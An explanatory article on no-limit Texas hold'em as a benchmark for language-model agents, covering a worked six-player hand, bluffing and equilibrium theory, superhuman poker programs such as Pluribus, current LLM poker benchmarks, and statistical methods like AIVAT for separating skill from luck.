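# No-limit poker as a test of strategic reasoning in language-model agents

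## The game, and why it is used to test language models

Texas hold'em is a form of poker, the family of card games in which players bet on who holds the best cards while keeping some of those cards hidden. In the no-limit version, a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. It is the most popular form of poker in the world, and computer scientists have used it as a test problem for many years. More recently, they have begun using it to test language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that learn from huge amounts of text and reply in text.

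A language model takes in and produces only text, so researchers connect it to the game through software called a harness. The harness describes the situation in words, extracts an action from the model's reply, and applies a rule when the reply contains no legal move (typically one more try, then a fold). A model that plays through a harness is a language-model agent.

### One hand at a six-player table

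Six players sit in clockwise order: Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Emil and Fay. Each has a stack of 200 chips. Fay has the dealer button, a marker that moves one seat clockwise after every hand and determines the order of play. Before anyone sees a card, Ana, on Fay's left, must put in 1 chip, the small blind, and Ben must put in 2, the big blind. Without these forced bets, a player could fold every hand until dealt a pair of aces and lose no chips while waiting.

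Every player then gets two cards face down, called hole cards. Fay gets the jack and ten of hearts. Players can see only their own hole cards, so game theorists call poker a game of imperfect information. Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole position.

The first of the four betting rounds, the pre-flop, starts with Carla, the player after the big blind. She can fold (give up the hand), call (match the 2 chips) or raise (put in more). She folds. Dev raises to 6, Emil folds, Fay calls, Ana folds and forfeits her chip, and Ben adds 4 to his blind to call. The pot holds 19 chips. Dev could also have raised to 4, to 17 or to all 200 (an all-in bet).

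Three shared cards, called the flop, now go face up on the table: the king of spades, the eight of hearts and the three of hearts. Ben checks, meaning that he stays in without betting. Dev bets 6, Fay calls, Ben folds, and the pot is now 31. Fay acts last in this round and every later one, so she sees what the others do before she decides. A player's place in this order is called their position, and a late position helps a player win more money.

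The fourth shared card, the turn, is the two of clubs. It does nothing for Fay, who still has four hearts and needs a fifth for a flush (five cards of one suit, a strong hand). Dev bets 10. Fay must pay 10 for a chance at the 41 chips now in the pot, and this price is her pot odds: the call breaks even if she wins 10 times in 51, or 19.6% of the time. She has seen six cards. Of the 46 she has not seen, nine are hearts, so the last card completes her flush 9 times in 46, which is also 19.6%. The expected value (EV) of an action is its average result over everything still unknown. If the hand simply ended with the next card, and a heart always won, the EV of calling would be

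(9/46 × 41) − (37/46 × 10) ≈ −0.02 chips,

or nothing at all.

So Fay cannot decide from the sum alone and has to consider what Dev might hold. If Dev has a pair of aces and would call another bet after a heart falls, calling now makes money. But if Dev has two higher hearts, Fay's flush would lose even if it came. Before the betting started, Dev could have held any of 1,225 two-card combinations, but a raise followed by two bets makes some of them far more likely than others. Dev's range is the set of hands Dev could hold, with a probability for each. Good players estimate ranges from the betting history and also consider what their own bets reveal.

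Fay calls. The fifth card, the river, is the six of hearts. Dev checks, Fay bets 35, Dev calls, and both show their cards (the showdown). Dev has the ace of spades and the king of diamonds for a pair of kings. Fay's flush wins the pot of 121 chips, 57 of them her own, for a profit of 64 chips, or 32 big blinds. If Dev had folded to the last bet, Fay would have won with any cards, without showing them. Bluffing is worthwhile because opponents may fold, but if a player never bluffed, opponents would soon stop calling their bets.

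One such hand is no evidence of skill, so players measure results over many hands, in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands (bb/100). Research papers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand instead, and 10 of those equal 1 bb/100. A useful floor is the loss rate of a player who folds every hand, which is 75 bb/100 in a heads-up (two-player) game, according to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) in *DeepStack*. At a six-player table, that player loses 25 bb/100, because they post the blinds less often. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100. That is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, while Fay won 32 big blinds in a single hand.

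A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability. An equilibrium strategy in heads-up poker also mixes actions at random, but the probabilities are far more complicated. A player who follows it cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the two keep swapping seats. Poker players call such a strategy "GTO", for game-theory optimal. A solver is a program that computes a close approximation to it, usually by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The program plays against itself a vast number of times, calculates how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, and shifts probability towards the better ones.

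### Programs that already beat professionals

John von Neumann and John Nash both used poker as an example in their founding papers on game theory. Computers took longer to master poker than chess, partly because of the game's size. Heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has just under 10^14 decision points, and researchers had essentially solved it by 2015. The no-limit version has more than 10^160 decision points.

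Within about three years, specialised programs overtook people at that game too. Moravčík and colleagues built DeepStack, which computed a new strategy at each decision and used a neural network to estimate the value of later situations. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won at 49.2 bb/100. The large margin was partly due to the opposition. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and Brown and Sandholm (2017) objected that the players were not heads-up specialists. Their own program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four heads-up specialists in January 2017 and won at 14.7 bb/100. Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* described Pluribus, which played six-player poker against five professionals at a time. It won at 4.8 bb/100 over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Computing its basic strategy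 would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

None of these programs learned from human games, and they could only play games. Machines can already play superhuman poker, so researchers who test language models on the game want to find out how well a general-purpose model can play using what it learned from text.

### The reasons test builders give

Most of the builders of these tests were dissatisfied with fixed question sets. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind run Game Arena, where language models play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf (a party game of hidden roles and open discussion). Google's launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (August 2025), describes two problems with fixed tests. As scores approach 100%, a test stops separating good models from better ones. And when a model has trained on much of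 the internet, it is hard to know whether it is solving a problem or remembering the answer. *Poker Agent* (2025), a test by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, also raises the problem of leaked test data. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, likewise point out that tests become less useful as scores near 100%.

Poker largely avoids the leakage problem. The cards change with every deal and the opponents react, so there is no answer key to memorise. But hold'em has only 169 distinct kinds of starting hand, and strategy guides discuss them one by one. A model could therefore rely heavily on remembered advice before the flop, though recall should help much less afterwards because the number of possible situations is so large. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in chess, where the models all favoured the Sicilian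 Defence, and added a version in which each game begins from one of 20 popular openings.

A second reason to use poker is that chips provide a score without a judge. The main alternative to fixed questions has been to let people, or other language models, judge which of two answers is better. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that such judges are inconsistent and tend to favour long or flattering answers. A model playing poker still needs to be given an aim, because it might otherwise reasonably decide to protect its stack or to play entertainingly. The Game Arena prompt, which professional players helped to write, therefore instructs the model to maximise expected value, to play GTO by default, and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

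Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) argue in *Poker Arena* that game-based tests combine different abilities into one score. They note that a single decision can require a player to choose a bet size, decide whether to bluff, model several different opponents and reason about expected value, and that a player may be good at some of these and poor at others. They therefore score nine abilities separately, in addition to counting chips. However, two of the nine, bluffing and reading opponents, need a language model as judge, which brings back some of the subjectivity that counting chips avoids.

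The third reason is that a game gets harder as the players improve. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a post by a Google DeepMind product manager, lists this among the attractions of games in general. It protects a test against saturation, but it also makes progress hard to see within a closed league, because one model's winnings are another's losses and the average stays at zero however well everybody plays. Measuring progress therefore requires an opponent that doesn't change.

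A strong reference player helps here, and poker has several. Provost and colleagues offer their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, as a standard opponent that any researcher can play through a public interface. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Matches against people are slow and expensive because top professionals expect to earn what they would have won at high stakes, and luck affects the results so much that a match can take weeks. A fixed opponent much stronger than current models leaves plenty of room to measure improvement and allows comparisons from one year to the next. GTO Wizard AI is proprietary, however, so outsiders have to judge its strength by its results.

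These four reasons would apply almost as well to chess. The reason to choose poker in particular is its hidden information. As Kelly notes, people rarely decide anything with the complete information of a chessboard. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in poker, about the state (the other players' hole cards and the cards to come) and about the other players' strategies. Fay faced both in her decision on the turn. Werewolf also has hidden information, but its players talk to each other, while players in these poker tests learn nearly everything about each other from bets and the cards shown.

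Vals AI also points to planning over several rounds, adjusting to opponents from hand to hand, and the length of the record, which can pass 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In one of its examples of how much the choices matter, several models played the same pair of aces with the same shared cards, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467.

### Two players or more

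Game Arena and the GTO Wizard test use two-player tables, Singla and colleagues use seven-player tables, and Vals AI uses ten-player tables. The larger tables are closer to poker as people usually play it, and there are good reasons to think they are harder.

Equilibrium play is no longer safe with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm explain that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy may still lose, because the guarantee holds only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Equilibria are also much harder to compute, and separately computed ones may not fit together. They illustrate the mismatch with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes their own place in it, the spacing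 will almost certainly be uneven. A player at a full table therefore has no single correct strategy to fall back on and has to pay more attention to what the others are doing.

More opponents also give a player more to keep track of. Before the flop, a heads-up player faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. Fay, with five opponents, faces about 1.2 quadrillion possible combinations of hidden hands. She has to weigh several opponents' ranges at once, though no player enumerates every combination. Those opponents have different habits, and some have yet to act. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *No limit*, called the step from two players to six "a big deal".

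Pluribus complicates this argument because it beat professionals at six-player poker, at very modest cost, even though its methods do not guarantee reaching an equilibrium with that many players. For a specialised program, then, the extra difficulty was less serious in practice than in theory. A language-model agent that does not run Pluribus's kind of search has to choose its actions in another way, and the extra players may well cause it more difficulty.

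Larger tables are harder to score. Brown and Sandholm gave this as a reason for choosing the heads-up game for Libratus. With two players, nobody can collude, and no weak player can make a mediocre one look brilliant by losing chips to them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise expect difficulty in giving each model fair credit once their platform moves beyond two-player games. Some builders have chosen the cleaner measurement of two-player games, and others the more demanding game at larger tables.

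### What the builders do not claim

Vals AI is the most modest about its test, which it describes as a product of curiosity that complements traditional benchmarks but does not replace evaluation on real professional tasks. It also warns that luck has a very large effect on its 100-hand games. For example, one model came top with one seating order but went broke early with a different one.

GTO Wizard's reference player does not adapt to its opponent. Provost and colleagues therefore say that their test detects actions that lose money against perfect play, but misses a player who takes reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. A model that always raises with its best hands and never with anything else could go unpunished in this test but lose heavily to an observant human. The test also covers only two-player games so far, though the company plans to add games with more players.

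Game Arena makes the boldest claim, that the abilities poker calls for apply directly to decisions under uncertainty in finance, supply chains and disaster response. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue this by analogy, since all their experiments are games. In those experiments, the model that came top at chess lost chips at poker, and they conclude that "strategic gameplay" covers several distinct abilities. If skill carries over so unevenly between games, a poker result alone is weak evidence about how a model would manage a supply chain.

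## What the theory of the game demands of a player

Most of what theorists know for certain about poker comes from games much smaller than hold'em, where they can calculate the best play exactly. The reasoning behind that play also applies to the full game, although the specific numbers do not.

### Bluffing and calling with hidden cards

On the turn, Fay has not seen 46 of the cards, so Dev could hold any of 1,035 two-card hands. Each hand puts the game in a different state, but Fay cannot tell these states apart. Game theorists call such a group of states an information set. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) explains that a strategy has to depend on the information set and not on the state, because players cannot act on information they lack. Fay therefore has to choose one action, or one set of probabilities for the possible actions, and use it against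 all 1,035 hands.

Dev knows just as little about Fay's cards, which is why she can bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses the simplest model of this situation. All the cards have been dealt. One player, the bettor, holds a hand that is certain either to win or to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor may check or bet, and the opponent may call a bet or fold.

Take the pot as 1 and the bet as b, so that b = 1 means a bet the size of the pot. Let q be the share of bluffs among the bettor's bets. An opponent who calls wins the pot and the bet from a bluff, and loses b to a strong hand, so the EV of calling is

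q(1 + b) − (1 − q)b.

Folding is worth 0. Calling is also worth 0 when

q = b/(1 + 2b).

With fewer bluffs than this, the opponent should always fold, and with more, the opponent should always call.

The right calling frequency comes from looking at the same bet from the bettor's side. If the opponent calls with probability d, a bluff wins the pot with probability 1 − d and loses b with probability d. Its EV is (1 − d) − db, which is 0 when

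d = 1/(1 + b).

| Size of the bet | Share of bluffs among bets | How often the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| Fay's river bet (35 into 51) | 29% | 59% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

Each player picks the frequency that leaves the other with nothing to choose between, which Ferguson and Ferguson call the Indifference Principle.

Suppose the bettor reaches the river with 12 strong hands and 36 weak ones, all equally likely, and bets the pot. The formula allows 6 bluffs. An opponent who calls all 18 bets wins two pots six times and loses one pot twelve times, and so breaks even. If the bettor bluffs with 12 weak hands, the opponent wins 24 pots and loses 12 over 24 calls, an average gain of half a pot per call. With only 3 bluffs, calling loses 0.4 of a pot on average, so the opponent folds and the strong hands win only what was already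 in the pot. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* reaches the same answer by a different method. It finds that a player who appears to have the winning hand a quarter of the time should bluff a pot-sized bet one time in six, and that the opponent should call half the time.

The 6 bluffs add substantially to the bettor's winnings. Because the opponent gains nothing by calling, the bettor does as well on average as if the opponent always folded, which would mean winning the pot with 18 of the 48 hands. A bettor who never bluffed would win it with only 12.

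No fixed plan is stable in this game. If the bettor bluffs with every weak hand, the opponent should always call. The bettor should then stop bluffing, the opponent should then always fold, and bluffing pays again. The cycle ends only when both players mix their actions at random in the right proportions. (The exception is a bettor with so few weak hands that bluffing with all of them is still not enough. For a pot-sized bet, this happens when more than two thirds of the bettor's hands are strong. The bettor then bets everything and the opponent folds.)

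At equilibrium, a player with a weak hand earns the same by betting or checking. No single bluff is therefore right or wrong, and the player can only err in the proportion of bluffs across all the hands they could hold. Even then, the player loses nothing until an opponent exploits the error. Against an opponent who calls exactly half the time, 12 bluffs do no worse than 6, which is why the GTO Wizard test doesn't detect such mistakes.

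A player also has to plan for hands they do not hold. According to Brown and Sandholm, the six-player program Pluribus first works out what it would do with every hand it could have in its position, balances its actions across them, and then acts on its real cards.

The same dependence breaks the look-ahead that chess programs use. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the failure with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will play each move a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all appear worth 0, so the program may always choose rock. But an opponent who notices will switch to paper, and rock is then worth −1. The value of a later position depends on how the player chooses among the ways of reaching it, so a program cannot give the position a fixed score and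 work backwards.

### Reading the betting history

A player's bets reveal something about their cards, because nobody bets strong and weak hands equally often. Suppose an opponent sees the flop with a strong hand 20% of the time. They bet a strong hand with probability 0.9 in each of the three remaining rounds, and a weak hand with probability 0.5 on the flop, 0.3 on the turn and 0.2 on the river. If they bet in all three rounds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that their hand is strong from 20% to about 86%.

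If the opponent bets all three times, the two explanations have these probabilities:

strong: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1458

weak: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0240

The chance of a strong hand is now 0.1458/(0.1458 + 0.0240), or about 86%, up from 20% before the first bet, 31% after it, and 57% after the second. The third bet, on the river, raised the estimate most because a player with a weak hand bets least often there.

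Now suppose the opponent checks the flop, checks the turn and bets the river:

strong: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0018

weak: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0560

If the opponent checks twice and then bets the river, the chance of a strong hand is about 3%. Suppose the river bet is the size of the pot and the player can beat only a weak hand. If the opponent also bet the first two rounds, the player should fold, because calling loses 0.58 of a pot on average. If the opponent checked both rounds, the player should call, which gains 1.9 pots on average. A player who ignored the first two rounds would put the chance of a strong hand at 53% in both cases and call both times, which would be a large mistake after three bets.

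These answers depend heavily on what the player assumes about the opponent. The 3% figure assumes that the opponent almost never checks a strong hand. If the opponent checked half of their strong hands on the flop and half on the turn, they would hold a strong hand 45% of the time after the same two checks and a bet.

Good players have a reason to check some strong hands. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) explains it with Kuhn poker, a toy game in which each player gets a single card. A player who bets only with an ace, or sometimes a king, gets calls only from aces, so betting the king loses money. The player does better to bet aces and occasionally bluff with a jack. But if they bet every ace, a check would reveal that they had no ace, and the others could bet against them freely. They therefore check some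 of their aces too. Poker players call this trapping, and it discourages opponents from betting after a check, much as bluffing encourages them to call a bet.

Experts store much of this reasoning as patterns. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a language-model agent about 60 such patterns in its instructions. In one, the opponent calls the agent's bets on the flop and turn, then checks the river. The opponent's range is "capped", meaning it contains few of the strongest hands, because the opponent would probably have raised with those earlier. The agent can then bet large with its best hands and with bluffs. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found misjudged ranges among the recurring errors in language models' reasoning.

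### Decisions that pay off later

The one-third share of bluffs for a pot-sized bet applies only when no more betting can follow. Ferguson and Ferguson extend their model to several rounds, still assuming that no later card changes who wins. In their example, the pot holds $20, the players can bet $260 more, and three rounds remain. The bettor does best to bet the pot each time: $20, then $60, then $180. If a quarter of the bettor's hands are strong, say 8 out of 32, the equilibrium looks like this:

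| Round | Strong hands that bet | Bluffs | Share of strong hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Second | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 67% |

The opponent calls half the time in each round. Most of the first bets are bluffs, which would be a serious mistake on the river but is correct here because the opponent may face two more, larger bets. The bettor gives up on 9 bluffs after the first call and 6 more after the second. A test that scored the first bet without considering the bettor's plan for later rounds would therefore misjudge it.

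The bettor also earns far more by spreading the money over three rounds than by betting it all at once. By their formulas, the bettor collects 27/32 of the original pot on average, or 84%. With a single bet of $260, the bettor could bluff with only about 7 hands alongside the 8 strong ones, and would collect 48%. The best size for the first bet depends on how much money the players have left to bet. If they had only $70, the bettor should bet half the pot in each round.

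Chips may also carry over from one hand to the next. A player who loses a large pot in a tournament has fewer chips for later hands and may be eliminated. The best play in one hand can therefore depend on its effect on the rest of the tournament, which makes the problem even larger. Miltersen and Sørensen studied the end of a two-player tournament with only 8,000 chips on the table and a big blind of 600. They judged the best overall strategy impossible to compute, and solved a restricted version in which the player either goes all-in or folds. Johanson notes that the Annual Computer Poker Competition avoided the problem by giving both players a full stack at the start of every hand, so that each hand was a separate game.

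A player needs many hands to learn how an opponent plays. Suppose a player suspects that half of an opponent's pot-sized river bets are bluffs, when a third would be correct. To separate the two possibilities by two standard errors, the player needs to see the cards behind about 32 such bets. If the opponent makes such a bet and shows the cards once in 100 hands, that takes about 3,200 hands. Brown and Sandholm likewise say that existing methods of exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. Their program Pluribus plays one fixed strategy against everyone.

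A player who doesn't adapt can stay at equilibrium, which is safe but, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out, not tailored to any particular opponent. Against the bettor with 12 strong hands and 12 bluffs, a player who calls half the time gains a quarter of a pot per bet on average. Always calling would gain twice as much, but if the bettor noticed and stopped bluffing, every call would lose a full pot.

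All these possible sequences of cards and bets make the game enormous. Johanson counted them for three versions of two-player no-limit hold'em from the Annual Computer Poker Competition:

| Blinds | Stacks | Game states | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | $1,000 | 7.2 × 10^75 | 7.2 × 10^72 |
| $1 and $2 | $400 | 1.4 × 10^51 | 1.4 × 10^48 |
| $50 and $100 | $20,000 | 6.3 × 10^164 | 6.4 × 10^161 |

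There are 990 states for every information set because nearly all states occur on the river, where an opponent could hold any of 990 hands.

The second and third versions both have stacks of 200 big blinds, so a human would play them in almost the same way. The third is more than 10^113 times larger only because players can bet any whole number of dollars and a dollar is a much smaller fraction of its big blind. Johanson doubts there is much benefit in distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000, and Pluribus considers at most 14 sizes for its own bet at a time. The figure of more than 10^160 decision points is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to play well. The game's size does rule out solving it without simplification, because standard CFR would need about 10^138 yottabytes of memory for the largest version.

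### What changes with a third player

The guarantee holds with two players because each loses only what the other gains. Suppose Dev plays his part of an equilibrium and Fay departs from hers. By definition, Fay cannot gain by departing, so Dev cannot be worse off. If Ben is also in the hand, Fay still cannot gain, but her change may move chips from Dev to Ben.

Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found that this can happen even without anyone leaving equilibrium. In their game, three players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck of four. There is one round of betting, with a single bet of one chip. The researchers derived an infinite family of equilibria in which the second player decides how often to bet with the two lowest cards, from never up to a quarter of the time. These are the results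 in chips per 100 hands:

| Player | Second player never makes these bets | Second player makes them as often as the family allows |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| Second | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Third | +4.2 | +5.2 |

The second player's choice increases the first player's loss by half but does not affect the second player's own result. A player who cares only about their own chips has no reason to prefer either option, and may never notice the transfer. Szafron and colleagues stress that the effect arises naturally in the game, without anyone intending it.

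The mismatch from the ring game can also occur in this game. If the second and third players follow strategies from different equilibria in the family, every player is using an equilibrium strategy, but in one such combination the second player loses 3.1 chips per 100 hands instead of 2.1 and could do better by changing strategy. This can't happen in a two-player game of this kind, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

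Opponents who deliberately cooperate can do more damage. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, the first analysis of a three-player poker model, Nash and Shapley calculated what each player could secure if the other two cooperated. When the bet equals the ante, the third player wins about 0.12 of an ante per hand at equilibrium. Against an alliance of the other two, that player can be sure of only 0.016.

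Bluffing and calling also become harder to plan with more than two players. Suppose a player bluffs for the size of the pot against two opponents, who decide one after the other. The bluff works only if both fold, and it breaks even if that happens half the time. The opponents can achieve this by each calling about 29% of the time, or by one calling half the time while the other always folds. The break-even condition doesn't determine how they should divide the calling. Every bluff succeeds if each relies on the other to call, but if each calls half the time, as in a two-player game, a bluff loses half the pot on average.

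A bet can have different purposes against different opponents. *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards* (2018) finds that, with six or more cards in the deck, some equilibrium bets with middling cards are bluffs against one opponent and value bets against the other. (A value bet is made in the hope that a worse hand will call.) A player therefore has to judge the strength of a hand against each opponent separately.

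### Why exploitability is no longer a simple score

In a two-player game, the exploitability of a strategy is how much less it earns against the opponent who plays best against it than it would earn at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, while mixing the three moves equally has an exploitability of 0. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) notes that this measure is well defined in the two-player setting, where one side wins what the other loses.

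With three players, neither half of the definition works. Different equilibria may give the same player different earnings, so there may be no single baseline. The worst case is also unclear, because the opponents may act separately or together. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses a broader definition that applies to all the players' strategies at once. It measures the largest gain any one player could make by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. A result of 0 still means an equilibrium, but the number describes the whole table, so it doesn't measure how well one agent would do against other opponents.

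Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) use a partial substitute in *Beyond Reasoning*. They built Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and trained a new opponent to win as much as possible at a table with two fixed copies of it. The opponent won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on what an opponent could win, since a better one might win more. The test also leaves out what two opponents could achieve by working together.

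Even finding an equilibrium is difficult. Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve three-player Kuhn poker with five cards instead of four, although each player has only 20 information sets. CFR is guaranteed to approach equilibrium in two-player games of this kind, but not with three players. In Ganzfried's tests on the five-card game, it did very well for the first several hundred iterations and then markedly worse.

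### How Pluribus got by without a guarantee

An equilibrium strategy may still be a good choice in practice. Ganzfried and colleagues entered one in a three-player Kuhn poker tournament against ten programs students had written for a class. Every group of three played repeated 3,000-hand matches, using the same cards in all six seating orders. The equilibrium program finished first despite the missing guarantee, winning about 11% more than the best student program. The game was tiny and the opponents were class projects, but they used a wide range of methods, including neural networks and opponent modelling.

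Brown and Sandholm went further and gave up equilibrium as the goal. They argue that no other concept from game theory had convincingly replaced it for larger tables, so they aimed for a program that consistently beat strong human players. Their program, Pluribus, kept the methods that had worked for two players. It first used a form of CFR to produce a rough strategy for the whole game, then searched during play for a better strategy for its current situation.

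To deal with the problem from the rock-paper-scissors example, Pluribus lets each player choose among four strategies for the play after its search stops, instead of assuming that everyone will follow one known strategy. The four are the rough strategy and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A one-sided plan then does badly in the search, because some opponent can switch to the version that punishes it.

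CFR keeps some guarantees with more players, but they are weak. For example, it eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do, and then actions that become so once those are removed. Ganzfried and colleagues concluded that a similar guarantee is of little use in full hold'em, where only a very small fraction of actions are bad in this sense. The evidence for Pluribus's strength therefore comes from its results against professionals, which a later section examines. Those results provide little evidence of how it would do against opponents who cooperated, since the professionals were competing with one another for prize money.

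Such methods may also work better in hold'em than in other games with many players. Dewey and colleagues point out that most players fold in the first betting round, so a large share of hands continue with only two. They consider it unclear how well programs like Pluribus would do if everyone stayed in for every round. Fay's hand took a little longer to come down to two players, but only she and Dev were left for the two largest bets.

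## Telling skill from luck

A strong professional who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands (5 bb/100) needs 640 hands, on average, to win the 32 big blinds that Fay won with her flush in one. Luck on this scale hides differences in skill, so researchers who compare language-model agents must either run a very large number of hands or remove some of the luck.

### How many hands a result needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of one hand's result in big blinds, a measure of how widely results scatter around their average. After n hands, the standard error of a win rate is

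100σ/√n bb/100.

The standard error is the typical gap between the measured win rate and the rate the player would show over an unlimited number of hands. If the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error after 5,000 hands is about 14 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), nearly three times a strong professional's win rate. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or ±28 bb/100. Halving the error takes four times as many hands, and a margin of ±5 bb/100 takes about 154,000 hands.

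The real value of σ depends on the game. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured a σ of 13.0 big blinds over a million two-player hands with stacks of 100 big blinds. Moravčík and colleagues report that DeepStack's win over professionals was just over four standard errors from zero, which implies a σ of up to 26. For six players, Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give a standard error for Pluribus's 10,000 hands that implies a σ of 8.8. This figure is probably lower because players at a full table fold most hands before the flop and lose little on them.

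| Game | σ (big blinds per hand) | Standard error after 5,000 hands (bb/100) | Hands for a 95% margin of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players, Pluribus | 8.8 | 12 | 119,000 |
| Round figure | 10 | 14 | 154,000 |
| Two players, Burch and colleagues | 13.0 | 18 | 260,000 |
| Two players, DeepStack | up to 26 | up to 37 | up to 1 million |

Comparing two agents takes even more hands. If each plays separately against the same opponent, both results have sampling error, so each agent must play twice as many hands for the difference to have the same margin of error as one agent's result.

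In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 bb/100, a huge margin by professional standards. With a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand, the standard error would be 4.6 bb/100, so the loss is about two standard errors from zero. Burch and colleagues describe the result as on the edge of statistical significance.

Testing a language model over many hands is expensive. PokerSkill (Li et al.) estimates that 150,000 hands would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each configuration of a frontier model.

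### Removing the luck from a hand

Pluribus lost chips in its match against the professionals, with a raw result of −7.0 bb/100. Brown and Sandholm reported a win of 4.8 bb/100 after adjusting for luck with AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool. The two figures differ by about 1.3 of the raw result's standard errors, which is ordinary bad luck.

AIVAT's basic idea is easiest to see in an all-in. Suppose Fay and Dev have put all their chips into a pot of 200 with one card to come, and Fay has an 80% chance of winning. She will collect either 200 chips or nothing. Her expected share before the card is 0.8 × 200 = 160, and neither player can change it. AIVAT therefore corrects the raw result by adding the expected value before the card minus the value after it.

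If Fay wins: 200 + (160 − 200) = 160

If Fay loses: 0 + (160 − 0) = 160

Her adjusted result is 160 either way. The correction is −40 four times in five and +160 once in five, so it averages zero.

Most cards arrive with more betting to come, when nobody knows exactly what the new situation is worth. The evaluator then needs a value function, which is a formula or program that estimates the worth of any situation. The estimates don't have to be right. If card c arrives with probability p(c) and the value function gives v(c), the correction is

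Σ p(c)v(c) − v(the card that came).

Over many deals, the second term averages exactly the same sum as the first. The correction therefore has a mean of zero for any value function chosen in advance, and adding it leaves the average result unchanged. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Fay's all-in shows what happens with good and bad estimates:

| Estimated value if Fay wins / loses | Adjusted result if she wins | If she loses | Average | Standard deviation |
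|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 200 | 0 | 160 | 80 |
| 200 / 0 (exact) | 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 150 / 50 (rough) | 180 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| 0 / 200 (backwards) | 240 | −160 | 160 | 160 |

A rough value function still removes half the spread, but a bad one adds to it. A value function that Kim and Sandholm trained on a small sample of hands raised the standard error of Pluribus's result from 8.8 to 9.9 bb/100. When they gave less weight to hands with uncertain estimates, the error fell to 7.5, at the risk of a small bias.

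AIVAT makes two further adjustments. One applies the same kind of correction to the luck in a player's own random choices, such as happening to bluff when the opponent is strong. This works if the evaluator knows the probabilities behind the choice.

The other adjustment averages over the hole cards Fay might have held. Dev can't see her cards, so he would have responded to the same bets in the same way whatever she held. An evaluator who knows Fay's strategy can work out how each possible hand would have done and average the results, weighting each hand by how likely she was to hold it and bet as she did. Dev's probabilities are the same for all of Fay's hands and cancel out of the calculation, so the evaluator doesn't need to know his strategy.

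Burch and colleagues added the adjustments one at a time in a two-player match between two copies of a program:

| Adjustments | σ (big blinds per hand) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | – |
| Cards | 10.6 | 18% |
| Cards, and averaging over hole cards | 8.0 | 38% |
| All of these, and the known player's decisions (AIVAT) | 4.0 | 69% |

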